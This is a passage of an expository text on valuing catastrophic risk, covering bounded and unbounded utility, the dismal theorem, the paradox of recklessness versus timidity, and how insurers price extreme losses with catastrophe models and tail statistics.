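With η = 2, the standard utility function C^(1−η)/(1−η) becomes −1/C. If today's consumption is set to 1, its utility is −1. Unlimited wealth would raise utility only to 0, a gain of one unit, while halving consumption lowers it to −2, a loss of one unit. No benefit, however large, can therefore outweigh an equally likely halving of consumption. Utility has a *ceiling* of 0 but no *floor*, because it falls without limit as consumption approaches zero.

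For every η above 1, utility has an upper bound but no lower bound, and the reverse is true for η below 1. With η = 0.5, for example, utility is 2√C, so a fall in consumption from 1 to zero lowers utility by two units, while gains have no limit. Logarithmic utility, where η is exactly 1, is unbounded in both directions.

A floor on utility limits how much a catastrophe can weigh against ordinary benefits, and a ceiling limits how much a benefit can weigh against ordinary losses. Utility must have a ceiling to keep expected utility finite in every version of the St Petersburg game. Bernoulli's logarithmic utility function gives the original game a finite expected utility, but if the prizes are exp(2^n) dollars instead of 2^n, the expected utility is infinite again. Karl Menger showed in 1934 that such a game exists for any utility function without a ceiling. Avoiding the dismal theorem's result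 requires a floor, and a ceiling does not help. Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues state in *Weitzman meets Nordhaus* (2011) that expected utility is finite for every possible distribution only if utility has both a floor and a ceiling.

A floor under utility does not guarantee a finite price for a sure unit of future consumption. When η is 0.5, marginal utility is 1/√C, which becomes infinite as consumption falls to zero. With a fat enough tail, the first unit stored for the future would be infinitely valuable, even though losing everything would lower utility by only two units. To rule this out, an analyst has to limit marginal utility, which automatically puts a floor under utility.

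### Pindyck's limit on marginal utility

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, argues that unlimited marginal utility makes little sense. Zero consumption usually means death, so someone close to it should place a very high but finite value on an extra unit. He suggests that marginal utility might stop rising at the value of a statistical life, or at some multiple of that value if the catastrophe would also prevent future generations from existing.

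In his model, T degrees of warming leave people with a share 1/(1 + T) of today's consumption, so marginal utility is (1 + T)^η. Above some temperature Tm it stays constant at

J(1 + Tm)^η,

where J is 1 if marginal utility simply stops rising and more than 1 if it jumps at that point. With η = 2, J = 2 and Tm = 15°C, people in the worst cases value an extra unit 512 times as much as people do today.

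Pindyck compares two distributions of warming by the end of the century, a thin-tailed exponential with a mean of 2°C and a power law with a tail index of 4/3 and a mean of 3°C. Both give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. The chance of at least 10°C is 0.67% under the exponential and 4.1% under the power law. With η = 2, J = 1 and no discounting, his formulas give the following prices for a sure unit of future consumption.

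| Tm | Consumption left at Tm | Price, thin tail | Price, fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 17% | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 9% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 5% | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| 99°C | 1% | 13.0 | 63 |
| 999°C | 0.1% | 13.0 | 298 |
| No limit | 0 | 13 | infinite |

The last temperatures are physically absurd and serve only to mark levels of consumption.

The thin-tailed distribution gives the higher price when Tm is below about 10°C, because it makes moderate warming more likely. The chance of at least 3°C of warming is 22% under the exponential distribution and 16% under the power law. If its mean is raised to 3°C, the exponential distribution gives the higher price up to a Tm of about 26°C. Pindyck concludes that one can infer little about policy just from whether a tail is fat or thin, and that the whole distribution matters.

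He is right if marginal utility stops rising early as consumption falls. If it keeps rising until people have lost 99% of their consumption, a guaranteed unit of consumption is almost five times as valuable under the fat tail as under the thin tail. Only the fat-tailed value keeps changing with the point at which marginal utility stops rising.

A finite price also lets society compare one catastrophe with another. Pindyck imagines twelve possible catastrophes, each of which would justify spending 10% of output if it were the only one. Society cannot spend 120% of its output, so it must spend less than 10% on each.

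### Utility functions that work with fat tails

Ikefuji and colleagues would rather replace the utility function than cut it off at a chosen point. They think the standard function is a good approximation at ordinary levels of consumption but a bad one near zero. In their view, the dismal theorem combines a distribution with a utility function that is unsuitable for it.

They work out which functions are suitable. *Absolute risk aversion*, A(C), is the rate at which marginal utility falls as consumption rises, as a proportion of marginal utility. Under common assumptions about risk aversion, the price of a sure unit is finite for every distribution exactly when

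∫ A(C) dC, taken from 0 up to some positive level of consumption, is finite.

This integral is the logarithm of the ratio of marginal utility at zero to marginal utility at the upper level, so the condition requires marginal utility to be finite at zero. Standard utility fails this condition because its absolute risk aversion is η/C, whose integral down to zero is infinite.

Two functions that pass are exponential utility, 1 − exp(−βC), and what Ikefuji and colleagues call Pareto utility,

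U(C) = 1 − (h / (C + h))^k.

The constants are chosen so that both functions resemble standard utility with η = 2 near today's consumption. For Pareto utility, k is 1.5 and h is a quarter of today's consumption. At lower consumption, the three functions differ greatly, as the marginal utilities below show (today's level is 1).

| Share of today's consumption left | Standard, η = 2 | Pareto | Exponential |
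|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 100 | 24 | 6.0 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 51 | 7.2 |
| 0 | infinite | 56 | 7.4 |

Ikefuji and colleagues put these functions into a simplified version of Nordhaus's model with two ten-year periods and a random shock to output. If the shock has a fat tail, expected welfare does not exist with standard utility but does with Pareto utility. With Pareto utility, the best policy also hardly depends on the tail. At the highest level of uncertainty they consider, it cuts 8.59% of emissions in the first decade if the shock is normally distributed and 8.61% if it has a fat tail.

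In another comparison, they make the tail fatter, which raises the chance of a catastrophe that leaves 80% of the world in extreme poverty from about one in 1.2 million to one in 36,000. The best emissions cut rises from 8.87% to 8.88%. They take this as evidence against Weitzman's claim that the results must be fragile.

But the result is stable largely because the bound is low. If marginal utility can never exceed 56 times today's level, an event with a chance of one in 36,000 adds at most 0.0016 to the price of a sure unit. With the limit of 10,000 implied by the value of a single life in Weitzman's model, it could add 0.28, and with his limit of 1,000,000 it could add 28. The shock also affects the whole economy and can be good or bad, so society responds to more uncertainty by investing more and cutting emissions slightly less. The model offers little guidance on protection against a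 single catastrophe.

Millner recommends a closely related function,

U(C) = ζ(ν + C/η)^(1−η),

where ζ only sets the scale and sign. When ν is zero this is standard utility, and when ν is positive, both utility and marginal utility are finite at zero. In an example with η = 4 and an extremely fat tail, raising ν from 0.001 to 1 lowers the price of a sure unit by a factor of about 100 million. Above 1, the price changes little, so Millner suggests that a value in that region would solve the problem.

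A drawback of that solution is that it makes relative risk aversion at today's consumption equal to 1/(ν + 1/η). This is below 1 whenever ν is at least 1, whereas Weitzman and many other economists consider 2 plausible. Conte and Kelly also report that some estimates of ν are far above 1 and others are negative.

Pareto utility is the same function in different notation, with η = 2.5 and ν = 0.1. These values give a risk aversion of 2 at today's consumption. If ν falls to 0.01, risk aversion today rises only to 2.4, but the limit on marginal utility rises from 56 to about 10,800. We would therefore learn very little about the bound from observing how people handle ordinary risks.

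### Bounded utility on the regulator's table

Let the regulator count gains as before but value a loss of x at

−B(1 − exp(−x/B)), with B = 200.

Small losses then count almost in full, and no loss can count for more than 200.

| Act | Safe | Dangerous, L = 1,000 | Dangerous, L without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | +10 | −198.7 | −200 |
| Safeguards | +7 | −78.7 | −200 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

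At L = 1,000, Proceed is best until p reaches 2.4%, Safeguards from there to 8.2%, and Stop above that. Without the bound, the switches came at 0.33% and 6.5%. The first switch moves proportionally much more because the bound reduces the loss under Proceed by four fifths but the loss under Safeguards by only about a fifth.

As L grows, Safeguards loses its advantage. It still prevents nine tenths of the physical damage, but the remaining tenth eventually counts for almost 200, as the full loss does. Once L exceeds about 2,400, Safeguards is not the best act at any p. With no limit on L, the regulator should choose Proceed if p is below 4.8% and Stop if it is higher.

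Safeguards that make a disaster less likely do not have this problem. Suppose they cut the probability from p to p/10 without changing the size of the loss. With no limit on L, their value is 7(1 − p/10) − 200p/10, which makes Safeguards the best act for any p between 1.6% and 34%. Under plain expected value, preventing nine tenths of disasters is worth as much as preventing nine tenths of the damage from each, but with a floor, preventing disasters is worth more, and the difference grows with L.

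If losses have no limit but their valuation has a floor, the valuation must eventually flatten out, and there the regulator becomes willing to gamble with losses. For example, a sure loss of 100 counts for 79, but a 10% chance of losing 1,000, with the same expected loss, counts for only 20. The functions used by Pindyck and by Ikefuji and colleagues avoid this because consumption stops at zero, so they can reach a finite floor there while people remain averse to risk, or at worst indifferent to it, all the way down.

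### How much depends on the bound

Weitzman replied that such repairs make the answer depend on a bound that nobody can measure. Changing B in the regulator's table shows how much the answer depends on that bound.

| B | L = 1,000: Proceed to Safeguards | L = 1,000: Safeguards to Stop | No limit on L: Proceed to Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.5% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| 200 | 2.4% | 8.2% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.56% | 6.9% | 1.0% |
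| 10,000 | 0.35% | 6.6% | 0.10% |
| No bound | 0.33% | 6.5% | 0 |

If the regulator knows that L is 1,000, the choice of B matters little once B is well above 1,000. If L has no limit, the decision switches from Proceed to Stop at p = 10/(10 + B), and this threshold keeps falling as B rises, however large B already is. Weitzman's reply is therefore correct for unbounded losses, although Pindyck is also correct that an infinite value is not credible.

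Millner offers a further defence of bounded utility, using a theorem by Graciela Chichilnisky. If utility is bounded and one act is better than another, changing the outcomes of sufficiently unlikely events cannot reverse the ranking. Millner concludes that the worst tail events then do not affect the choice of policy, even if the floor on utility is extremely low.

That conclusion is too strong, because the theorem does not establish how small the probability must be. Suppose that one act leads another by 5 units. With a floor of −200, a change in an event can reverse the ranking only if the event has a probability of at least a few percent. With a floor of minus a billion, a probability of a few in a billion is enough. A cut-off exists in both cases, but it depends on the bound, which Weitzman said nobody could measure.

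A regulator may not need to measure B precisely. If p is at least 1%, Stop beats Proceed for every B above 990, even with no limit on L. The regulator then only has to judge whether the worst catastrophe is more than 99 times as bad as success is good.

### Evidence that could set a bound

Values of statistical life are the most obvious evidence. Weitzman assumes that each life is worth about 100 years of one person's consumption, which makes the lives of everyone now alive worth about 100 years of world consumption. If the regulator treats this as the worst possible loss, and success with the technology is worth five years of world consumption, B is 200. If success is worth only half a year, B is 2,000, and with no limit on L the regulator switches from Proceed to Stop at 0.5% instead of 4.8%.

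These values come from people who accept slightly higher or lower risks to themselves, in a world that will carry on if they die. Adding them up assumes that eight billion deaths at once are no worse than eight billion separate deaths. Weitzman thinks the best anyone can hope for with extreme catastrophes is an estimate accurate to within a factor of ten.

The method also leaves out future generations. If they count equally, even the very pessimistic estimate of 10^28 future people that Newberry reported would raise B by a factor of about 10^18. Studies of wages or safety equipment can't show whether to include them.

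Even if each person's utility has a floor, society's may not. Millner gives an example in which everyone has the same consumption C and a utility of −(v + C)^(−φ), where φ is a person's aversion to risk and varies between people. At zero consumption, with v = 0.1, a person with φ = 2 has a utility of −100 and a person with φ = 10 has a utility of −10 billion. Average utility is then minus infinity if φ follows a gamma distribution whose variance is more than 0.43 times its mean. The cause is a tiny group of extremely cautious people, whom a survey or a public budget would probably miss.

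Knowing how a disaster would happen can sometimes put a direct bound on the physical loss. Weitzman compares climate change with genetically modified crops. He argues that natural selection has tested many combinations of genes over millions of years, so a plant bred for traits people like is unlikely to outcompete wild species. He admits this argument is loose, but it gives a reason to expect limited damage without having to observe a disaster first. He does not think climate science offers a comparable reason.

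Ikefuji and colleagues suggest finding a bound indirectly. Experts give acceptable ranges for a model's inputs, policymakers give acceptable ranges for its outputs, and both groups revise their ranges until they overlap. In an example, the model's probabilities of catastrophe are at first much lower than the levels Ikefuji and colleagues consider acceptable. They then assume a more volatile economy, which brings the probabilities closer to those levels, even though the economy's actual volatility does not depend on what anyone finds acceptable.

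Their preferred version also fails one of their own checks. They think a reasonable value for avoiding the worst catastrophe, per unit of probability, is about 100 times a decade's consumption, but the model gives about 20,000 times. They advise against relying heavily on this figure because such values are hard to measure.

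## The costs of unbounded and of bounded value

Measurement has not settled whether utility should have a floor, or where that floor should be. Philosophers have approached the first question by asking what each answer implies. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that both answers have consequences that are hard to accept.

### Fifty thousand good trades

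In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years and works with probability 0.999. He keeps repeating the offer, each time multiplying the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999.

| Trades accepted | Years of life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
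| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade looks excellent on its own, but a person who accepts all of them gives up a sure year of life and almost certainly dies that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for ranking such gambles has at least one of these properties:

- *Recklessness*: for any sure payoff, however good, and any probability above zero, however small, there is a finite payoff so large that the small chance of it is better than the sure payoff.
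- *Timidity*: however strictly one defines a "slight" fall in probability, there is some payoff for which no increase in size can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
- *Non-transitivity*: some gamble A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

To prove this, suppose a theory is not timid. Then, for some definition of "slight", a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a slight fall in its probability. Suppose a fall of 0.1% counts as slight. We can start with any sure payoff, lower its probability by 0.1%, and raise the payoff until the new gamble is better than the old one. After 13,809 such steps the probability is below one in a million, and further steps bring it below any positive number. Each gamble is better than the one before it, so if the ranking is transitive, the last gamble is better than the sure payoff, which makes the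 theory reckless.

The proof still works even if "slight" is defined so that steps must get smaller and smaller near some probability, such as 1%. Some probabilities just above 1% and some just below it must still count as only slightly different from 1%, so one step can reach 1% and the next can pass it.

Beckstead and Thomas do not explore non-transitivity in depth, though they accept that the drawbacks of the other two options are a reason to take it more seriously.

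### The same choice with losses

The regulator's problem is about losses, so the trades must be reversed. Suppose that a person faces 10^50,000 years of suffering with a probability below 1 in 10^21. Each trade divides the years of suffering by ten and multiplies their probability by about 1.001. Each trade seems worth taking, but together they turn a negligible risk into the certainty of a year of suffering.

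*Negative recklessness* means accepting a sure harm, however large, to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently vast one. *Negative timidity* means refusing to replace a vast harm with a much smaller one because the smaller one is slightly more probable.

Under expected value, the choice between them depends on whether badness has a limit. Let v(x) be how bad a loss of x is. A chance p of losing y is worse than surely losing x if p · v(y) is greater than v(x), so y must be more than 1/p times as bad as x. If badness has no limit, there is such a y for every x and every p, and the result is negative recklessness. If badness can never exceed B, then p · v(y) can never exceed pB, so when v(x) is greater than pB, no y is bad enough to make the chance of losing it worse than surely losing x.

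A floor also produces negative timidity. Once a loss has more than 99.9% of the maximum badness, cutting its probability by a relative 0.1% outweighs any increase in its size. With the bounded valuation used earlier, where B is 200, the regulator would rather face a 9.99% chance of losing a trillion than a 10% chance of losing 1,400.

Making a moderate sacrifice to avoid an unlikely harm is ordinary good sense. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, describes a woman with a minor cough who skips her mother's birthday party because of a small chance that she would give her grandfather COVID-19. She has probably disappointed her mother for nothing, but her decision can still be right. Beckstead and Thomas think their arguments are strongest against negative timidity, because an additional year of misery does not seem less bad when many others have come before it.

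Changing the attitude to risk does not necessarily avoid recklessness. Lara Buchak's theory of risk replaces each probability p with a weight r(p). If r(p) is p², a one-in-a-million chance counts as only one in a trillion, but a payoff with a million times more utility offsets this, so the theory is still reckless unless utility is bounded. Ignoring small probabilities altogether avoids recklessness but is another form of timidity.

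### Gambles better than all their outcomes

The usual objection to unbounded utility is that it allows St Petersburg games with infinite expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless theory has a similar problem, even if it does not use expected utility.

For any payoff x₀, recklessness implies that there is a payoff x₁ such that a 1/2 chance of x₁ is better than x₀ for sure. It also implies that there is an x₂ such that a 1/4 chance of x₂ is better than x₁ for sure, and so on. A gamble could then pay xₙ if a fair coin first lands tails on toss n. This gamble is at least as good as a 1/2^n chance of xₙ and nothing otherwise, which is better than xₙ₋₁ for sure. The gamble is therefore better than every payoff it can produce.

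This conflicts with a principle that is very hard to give up: a gamble is better than another if it is better than every possible outcome of the other. Here the gamble is better than each of its own possible outcomes, so the principle implies that it is better than itself.

In the version with losses, the gamble is worse than every loss it can produce, so whoever faces it should be relieved by any result. A regulator who uses expected value has the same problem with losses that have a tail index of 1 or less, such as those from nuclear accidents.

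Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, uses such gambles to show that a reckless person can knowingly end up worse off than necessary. Suppose that two gambles depend on the same tosses of a blue coin, and one always pays more than the other. After seeing the result of the better gamble, the player may swap that result for a gamble on a green coin, which is slightly worse than either blue gamble. A reckless player will always swap, because the green gamble is better than any single payoff. The player knows this in advance, so they treat the better blue gamble as if it were the green one and choose the worse blue gamble instead. Choosing the better blue gamble and keeping its result would have paid more in every case.

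Tarsney finds this argument against recklessness strong but not conclusive. A defender of recklessness can reply that even a rational person sometimes cannot avoid such results when gambles have infinitely many outcomes.

Recklessness also leads to an obsession with infinite payoffs. If a tiny chance of some finite payoff is better than a sure thing, the same chance of an infinite payoff must be better too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a future society that can either build a utopia or research ways of achieving infinite value, though it is nearly certain that none are possible. A reckless society would probably spend almost everything on the research, and would continue after every failure unless it became completely certain that success was impossible.

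### The price of a bound

Timidity can look like ordinary caution until one breaks a choice into steps. Suppose a rescue plan has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. A timid person might refuse to lower that chance to 9.9%, no matter how many more people the plan could then save.

The first change makes the plan save 10,000 people in 99% of the cases where it works and 999 in the other 1%. This seems much better. The next change raises 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers 999 to 998. After 1,000 changes, the plan has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid person with transitive preferences must reject at least one change, even though each one reduces the number saved by at most one and, when the plan works, almost always multiplies it by ten.

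Bounded value also requires extreme attitudes to risk. Suppose that 10^10 happy years are very close to the ceiling, and that a coin toss gives a person 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The person should refuse to raise the prize to 10^80 happy years if this adds one second to the misery. A floor has the opposite effect. If 10^10 years of misery are very close to the floor, the person should let the penalty for heads grow from 10^10 to 10^80 years of misery to gain one happy second on tails.

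Another cost of bounding value is that choices depend on remote events that nobody can affect. Suppose that the regulator's floor of −200 covers all disaster losses, wherever and whenever they happen, while gains still count in full. If an unrelated disaster, perhaps in another galaxy or in ancient Egypt, has already caused a loss of 2,000, a further loss of 1,000 counts for only 0.009 instead of 198.7. Proceed is then the best act until p reaches 99.8%, compared with 2.4% without the earlier disaster.

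The regulator can avoid this result with a different curve. If it adds gains and losses into one total, w, and values that total at 200(exp(w/200) − 1), a known loss elsewhere never changes how it ranks acts. This curve still has a floor of −200 but no ceiling, so it makes the regulator reckless about gains. Russell proves more generally that, under some further assumptions about how to compare gambles, anyone whose choices do not depend on known remote events must be reckless about gains, losses or both.

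Even a small doubt about the floor is enough to make the regulator negatively reckless. Suppose that the regulator gives 99% weight to the valuation with a floor of −200 and 1% weight to plain losses. A very large loss L then counts for about 198 + L/100, which grows without limit as L grows. Beckstead and Thomas show that this happens to anyone who gives any credence to a reckless theory and uses expected utility for uncertainty about values as well as about facts. One alternative is to follow whichever theory seems most likely to be true, which here would keep the floor.

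### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Philosophers often call recklessness *fanaticism*, and Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that we should accept it. In its main example, a donor can spend $2,000 either on bednets that will certainly save one life or on research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives, so expected value favours it even if that chance is 1 in 10^100.

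Wilkinson shares the intuition that this is wrong but does not trust it, because people reason badly about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a one-in-a-hundred chance of being a false positive as when it had a one-in-a-million chance.

His strongest argument uses *stochastic dominance*. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach at least one. Most decision theorists agree that the dominant gamble is better.

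Suppose someone who rejects fanaticism does not consider a particular long shot better than a safe act. Learning exactly how well life went in the ancient Indus Valley should not change their mind. But if they are uncertain enough about that history, the total value of the world under the long shot can stochastically dominate the total under the safe act. They must then judge the long shot better today, while knowing that they would withdraw that judgement if they learned the history, whatever it turned out to be. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

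Russell replies that the principle behind this argument, that an option is not better now if it would be no better whatever one learned, also refutes fanaticism. If one of two independent St Petersburg gambles pays slightly more than the other at each probability, it is better by stochastic dominance. Yet once its result is known, it is a finite payoff, which is no better than the other, still unplayed gamble.

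He finds a similar contradiction in the idea that unaffected galaxies never matter. Let W be a St Petersburg gamble that creates 2, 4, 8 and so on happy lives with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Gambles X and Y both depend on one extra coin toss. X creates one life on heads and 2W − 1 lives on tails, and Y does the reverse. X and Y each have a 1/2 chance of one life, a 1/4 chance of three, a 1/8 chance of seven and so on, which is one life fewer than W at each probability, so W is better than either. If distant galaxies never matter, W here and W far away must be better than X here and Y far away, even though both combinations always create exactly 2W lives.

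Restricting these principles to finite cases removes the contradictions, and with some added assumptions the restricted versions support fanaticism again. But Russell asks why anyone should trust a principle in finite cases if the reasoning behind it applies equally to infinite ones, and he does not take a side. Barrett is more confident that we can reject fanaticism. His *In Defence of Moderation* argues that the more plausible moderate views escape some of the objections, and that fanatics face the rest too.

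### Permissivism

Tarsney accepts *permissivism*, the view that rationality requires neither fanaticism nor its opposite. His main reason for rejecting fanaticism is the coin-swapping example, and his argument against the opposite view concerns small differences in probability.

Tarsney (2023) points out in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that real choices are rarely between a sure gain and a tiny chance of a vast one. Spending on safety, for example, usually lowers an existing risk of extinction by a small amount. Anyone who wants to limit the weight given to tiny probabilities should also want to limit the weight given to tiny changes in probability.

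But a general limit leads to circular preferences. Suppose a person always prefers a sure gain of one unit to a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of avoiding a much worse outcome. Imagine a million equally likely states with payoffs of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to a million. If every payoff rises by one unit and the highest then falls from 1,000,001 to 1, the person sees the overall change as an improvement, because the reduction affects only one state in a million. After a million such improvements, every state has its original payoff.

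Bounded utility avoids the circle because it does not always limit the weight of small differences. If the world's utility will probably be close to the upper bound, saving one more life adds almost nothing to expected utility, so a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction can be worth more than saving a life for certain.

Permissivism therefore allows any bounded utility function that gives better outcomes higher utility. It also allows people to have no settled preference in some extreme cases. With no limit on L, the regulator would choose Proceed over Stop for any p below 10% if B = 90, but would choose Stop for any p above 0.1% if B = 9,990. Both bounds are rationally permissible, so permissivism alone does not determine the regulator's choice when p is between 0.1% and 10%.

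### How background uncertainty narrows the choice

In practice there may be less freedom than this. Tarsney (2018) argued in *Exceeding Expectations* that uncertainty about things we cannot affect makes stochastic dominance agree with expected value in many cases. The 2026 book applies this to real decisions, assuming that the value of the world is the sum of the value of all lives, with each place and time counting equally.

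For example, compare a sure gain of 1 with a 10% chance of gaining 20. The sure gain raises the world's total value to a given level if the background value is at most 1 short of it. The gamble has a 10% chance of doing so if the background value is at most 20 short. If the background is so uncertain that all shortfalls up to 20 are about equally likely, the gamble is about twice as likely to make the difference, whatever the level. It then stochastically dominates the sure gain, even for someone with a bounded utility function. This holds at extreme levels only if the background distribution has fat enough tails.

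Under Tarsney's rough test, a long shot with a vast payoff dominates a sure gain if its probability is greater than the sure gain divided by the width of the middle half of the background distribution. He estimates that uncertainty about past lives on Earth alone makes this width at least billions of human lives. If the width is one billion lives, a one-in-a-billion chance of a vast benefit is about enough to match saving one life for certain.

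The same test applies to losses. If the regulator gives up a gain of 10 to avoid a 0.1% chance of a vast loss, Stop dominates Proceed when the background is wider than about 10,000 units, so the choice of B no longer matters.

When probabilities are small enough, stochastic dominance fails and the choice of utility function matters again. For example, any of us might unknowingly be carrying a new pathogen that could cause human extinction. Maximizing expected value could require us to wear full protective equipment to work every day, but stochastic dominance probably does not.

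These results require precise probabilities, which Tarsney assumes throughout. A range is sometimes enough, because if Stop dominates Proceed at p = 0.1%, it also does so at every higher p. But a range may include values on both sides of the threshold. Tarsney compares saving one life for about $3,500 with spending the same amount on reducing the risk of extinction. His two estimates imply that the money would lower the risk by about 1.4 in 10^13 or 3.5 in 10^10. After he allows for the chance that humanity survives but achieves little, the lower estimate is below the threshold and the higher one is above it. He thinks spending on extinction risk probably dominates saving the life, but this depends on how much weight the higher estimate deserves.

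## How catastrophe models and insurers treat extreme losses

Insurers cannot wait for these disputes to be settled, because every year they must quote prices for cover against hurricanes, earthquakes and cyberattacks. They use catastrophe models to estimate the losses, then cap what they promise to pay.

### From simulated storms to an exceedance curve

A *catastrophe model* is a computer simulation that estimates how much rare events would cost the owners or insurers of particular property. It begins with a catalogue of simulated events, such as storms with a given path and wind speed, each with an estimated yearly frequency. Modellers use physics as well as past records, so the catalogue can include storms stronger than any yet observed. They combine the catalogue with a list of the exposed buildings and their values. A *vulnerability curve* then converts the wind speed at each building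 into the share of the building's value that the storm destroys. Finally, the model applies the terms of the insurance contract to calculate how much of the damage the insurer pays for.

For example, suppose an insurer covers $1 billion of coastal property against four possible storms, at most one of which strikes in any year. The contract pays for damage above $10 million, up to a maximum payment of $200 million.

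| Yearly chance of storm | Share of value destroyed | Damage | Insurer pays | Chance of damage at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | $20 million | $10 million | 12.6% |
| 2% | 10% | $100 million | $90 million | 2.6% |
| 0.5% | 30% | $300 million | $200 million | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 70% | $700 million | $200 million | 0.1% |

The last two columns show why insurers care about the contract terms as well as the storms. The final column is the *exceedance curve*, the chance that a year's loss reaches each size. Expected damage is $6.2 million a year, and the insurer's expected payment is $4 million.

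A century of records is too short to confirm that the worst storm has a yearly chance of 0.1%. If the true chance is 0.5%, the expected damage rises by 45%, to $9 million, but the insurer's expected payment rises by only 20%, to $4.8 million.

### Extending the curve beyond the data

When modellers cannot simulate the worst events, they can extend the curve with *extreme value theory*, the statistics of very large observations. Its main tool is the generalized Pareto distribution. For losses above a high threshold u, the chance that the excess is greater than y is

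(1 + y/(as))^(−a),

where a is the tail index and s sets the scale. As a grows without limit, this becomes the thin-tailed exponential exp(−y/s). A standard theorem establishes that this family approximates the tail of most common distributions as closely as one likes if the threshold is high enough.

Conte and Kelly explain that analysts usually fit the distribution only to losses above the threshold, because a fit to all the data mostly matches the middle of the distribution. This leaves few observations, as with the Hill estimator. One check is the *mean excess*, the average amount by which losses above a threshold u exceed it. For the simple power law, the mean excess is u/(a − 1), so with a = 1.5, losses above 100 exceed it by 200 on average, and losses above 1,000 exceed it by 2,000. The check is unreliable when a is 1 or less, because the true mean excess is infinite but every sample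 gives a finite one.

The remaining error can be very large. Suppose an insurer has records of 1,000 storms over 40 years, and the largest 20 each cost more than $100 million. From those 20, it estimates a tail index of 1.5, with a 95% interval from about 0.84 to 2.16.

| Tail index | Storm loss with a yearly chance of 1 in 200 | Storm loss with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.16 | $840 million | $5.2 billion |
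| 1.5 | $2.2 billion | $29 billion |
| 0.84 | $24 billion | $2.5 trillion |

The upper end of the interval is almost 30 times the lower end for the 1-in-200 loss and almost 500 times for the 1-in-10,000 loss. An insurer can narrow this range for storms because the damage to a building cannot exceed its value, but liability claims have no comparable limit.

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

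*Value at risk* is the amount that a year's losses have only a given chance of exceeding. The European Union's insurance rules, Solvency II, require insurers to hold enough capital to cover their value at risk at the 99.5% level, which losses have a 1-in-200 chance of exceeding in a year. In the four-storm example, that amount is $300 million, and it would be the same if the worst storm destroyed everything.

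*Expected shortfall* is the average loss in the years beyond that point. In the example, a fifth of the worst 0.5% of years have damage of $700 million and the rest have $300 million, so the expected shortfall is $380 million.

Under the simple power law, losses above any level v, divided by v, follow the same power law. These ratios have a mean of a/(a − 1), so expected shortfall is a/(a − 1) times value at risk.

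| Tail index a | 1-in-200 value at risk | Expected shortfall | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.8 | 8.8 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 14 | 28 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 124 | 1,360 | 11 |
| 1 | 200 | infinite | infinite |
| 0.7 | 1,940 | infinite | infinite |

Value at risk is finite for every tail index, which is convenient for a regulator, but it leaves out the worst losses. In the regulator's table, let p be the chance of disaster within one year. At p = 0.4%, value at risk under the 1-in-200 standard includes no loss for Proceed, however large the disaster loss L is, but at p = 0.6% it includes all of L. Expected shortfall has no such jump. It is 798 at p = 0.4% and L = 1,000, and it grows without limit as L does.

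### A finite price for one layer

Even when the expected loss is infinite, an insurer can calculate a price for part of it. Suppose that the chance of a loss above x is 1/x, the power law with an index of 1. A contract covers the *layer* from 10 to 100, which means that it pays whatever part of the loss lies between those two amounts. The insurer pays the unit of cover at height x only if the loss exceeds x, so the expected payment is the area under the exceedance curve:

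∫ (1/x) dx, from 10 to 100, which is ln 10, or about 2.3.

Each tenfold layer above it has the same expected payment, but a contract with a limit includes only some of these layers.

| Layer | a = 1.1 | a = 1 | a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 6.6 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 13 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 26 |

A wrong tail index affects the expected payment less in the lower layers. The expected payments at a = 1.1 and a = 0.7 differ by a factor of four in the first layer and 26 in the third. This gives insurers a good reason to avoid the highest layers or charge heavily for them.

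The contract limit works like the bounds on loss and utility discussed earlier, except that the two parties can choose it without agreeing on how bad the worst catastrophe would be. But the limit protects only the insurer, and someone else still bears the loss above it.

### Losses above the layer

The policyholder is next in line, but a company can lose only what it owns. Once it is bankrupt, its victims bear the rest.

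This changes which act a private developer would choose from the regulator's table. Suppose the developer receives all the gains but has assets of only 50. At L = 1,000, a disaster causes a loss of 1,000 under Proceed and 100 under Safeguards. Either loss would bankrupt the developer, so Safeguards saves it nothing if the technology is dangerous, and it costs the developer 3 if the technology is safe. The developer prefers Proceed to Safeguards at every p below 100%, and to Stop at every p below 17%.

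Compulsory insurance could partly correct this. If the developer had to buy cover up to 200, at a premium equal to the expected payment, and had no liability beyond that, it would switch from Proceed to Safeguards at p = 2.9%. If it had to insure the whole loss at a premium set the same way, it would switch at 0.33%.

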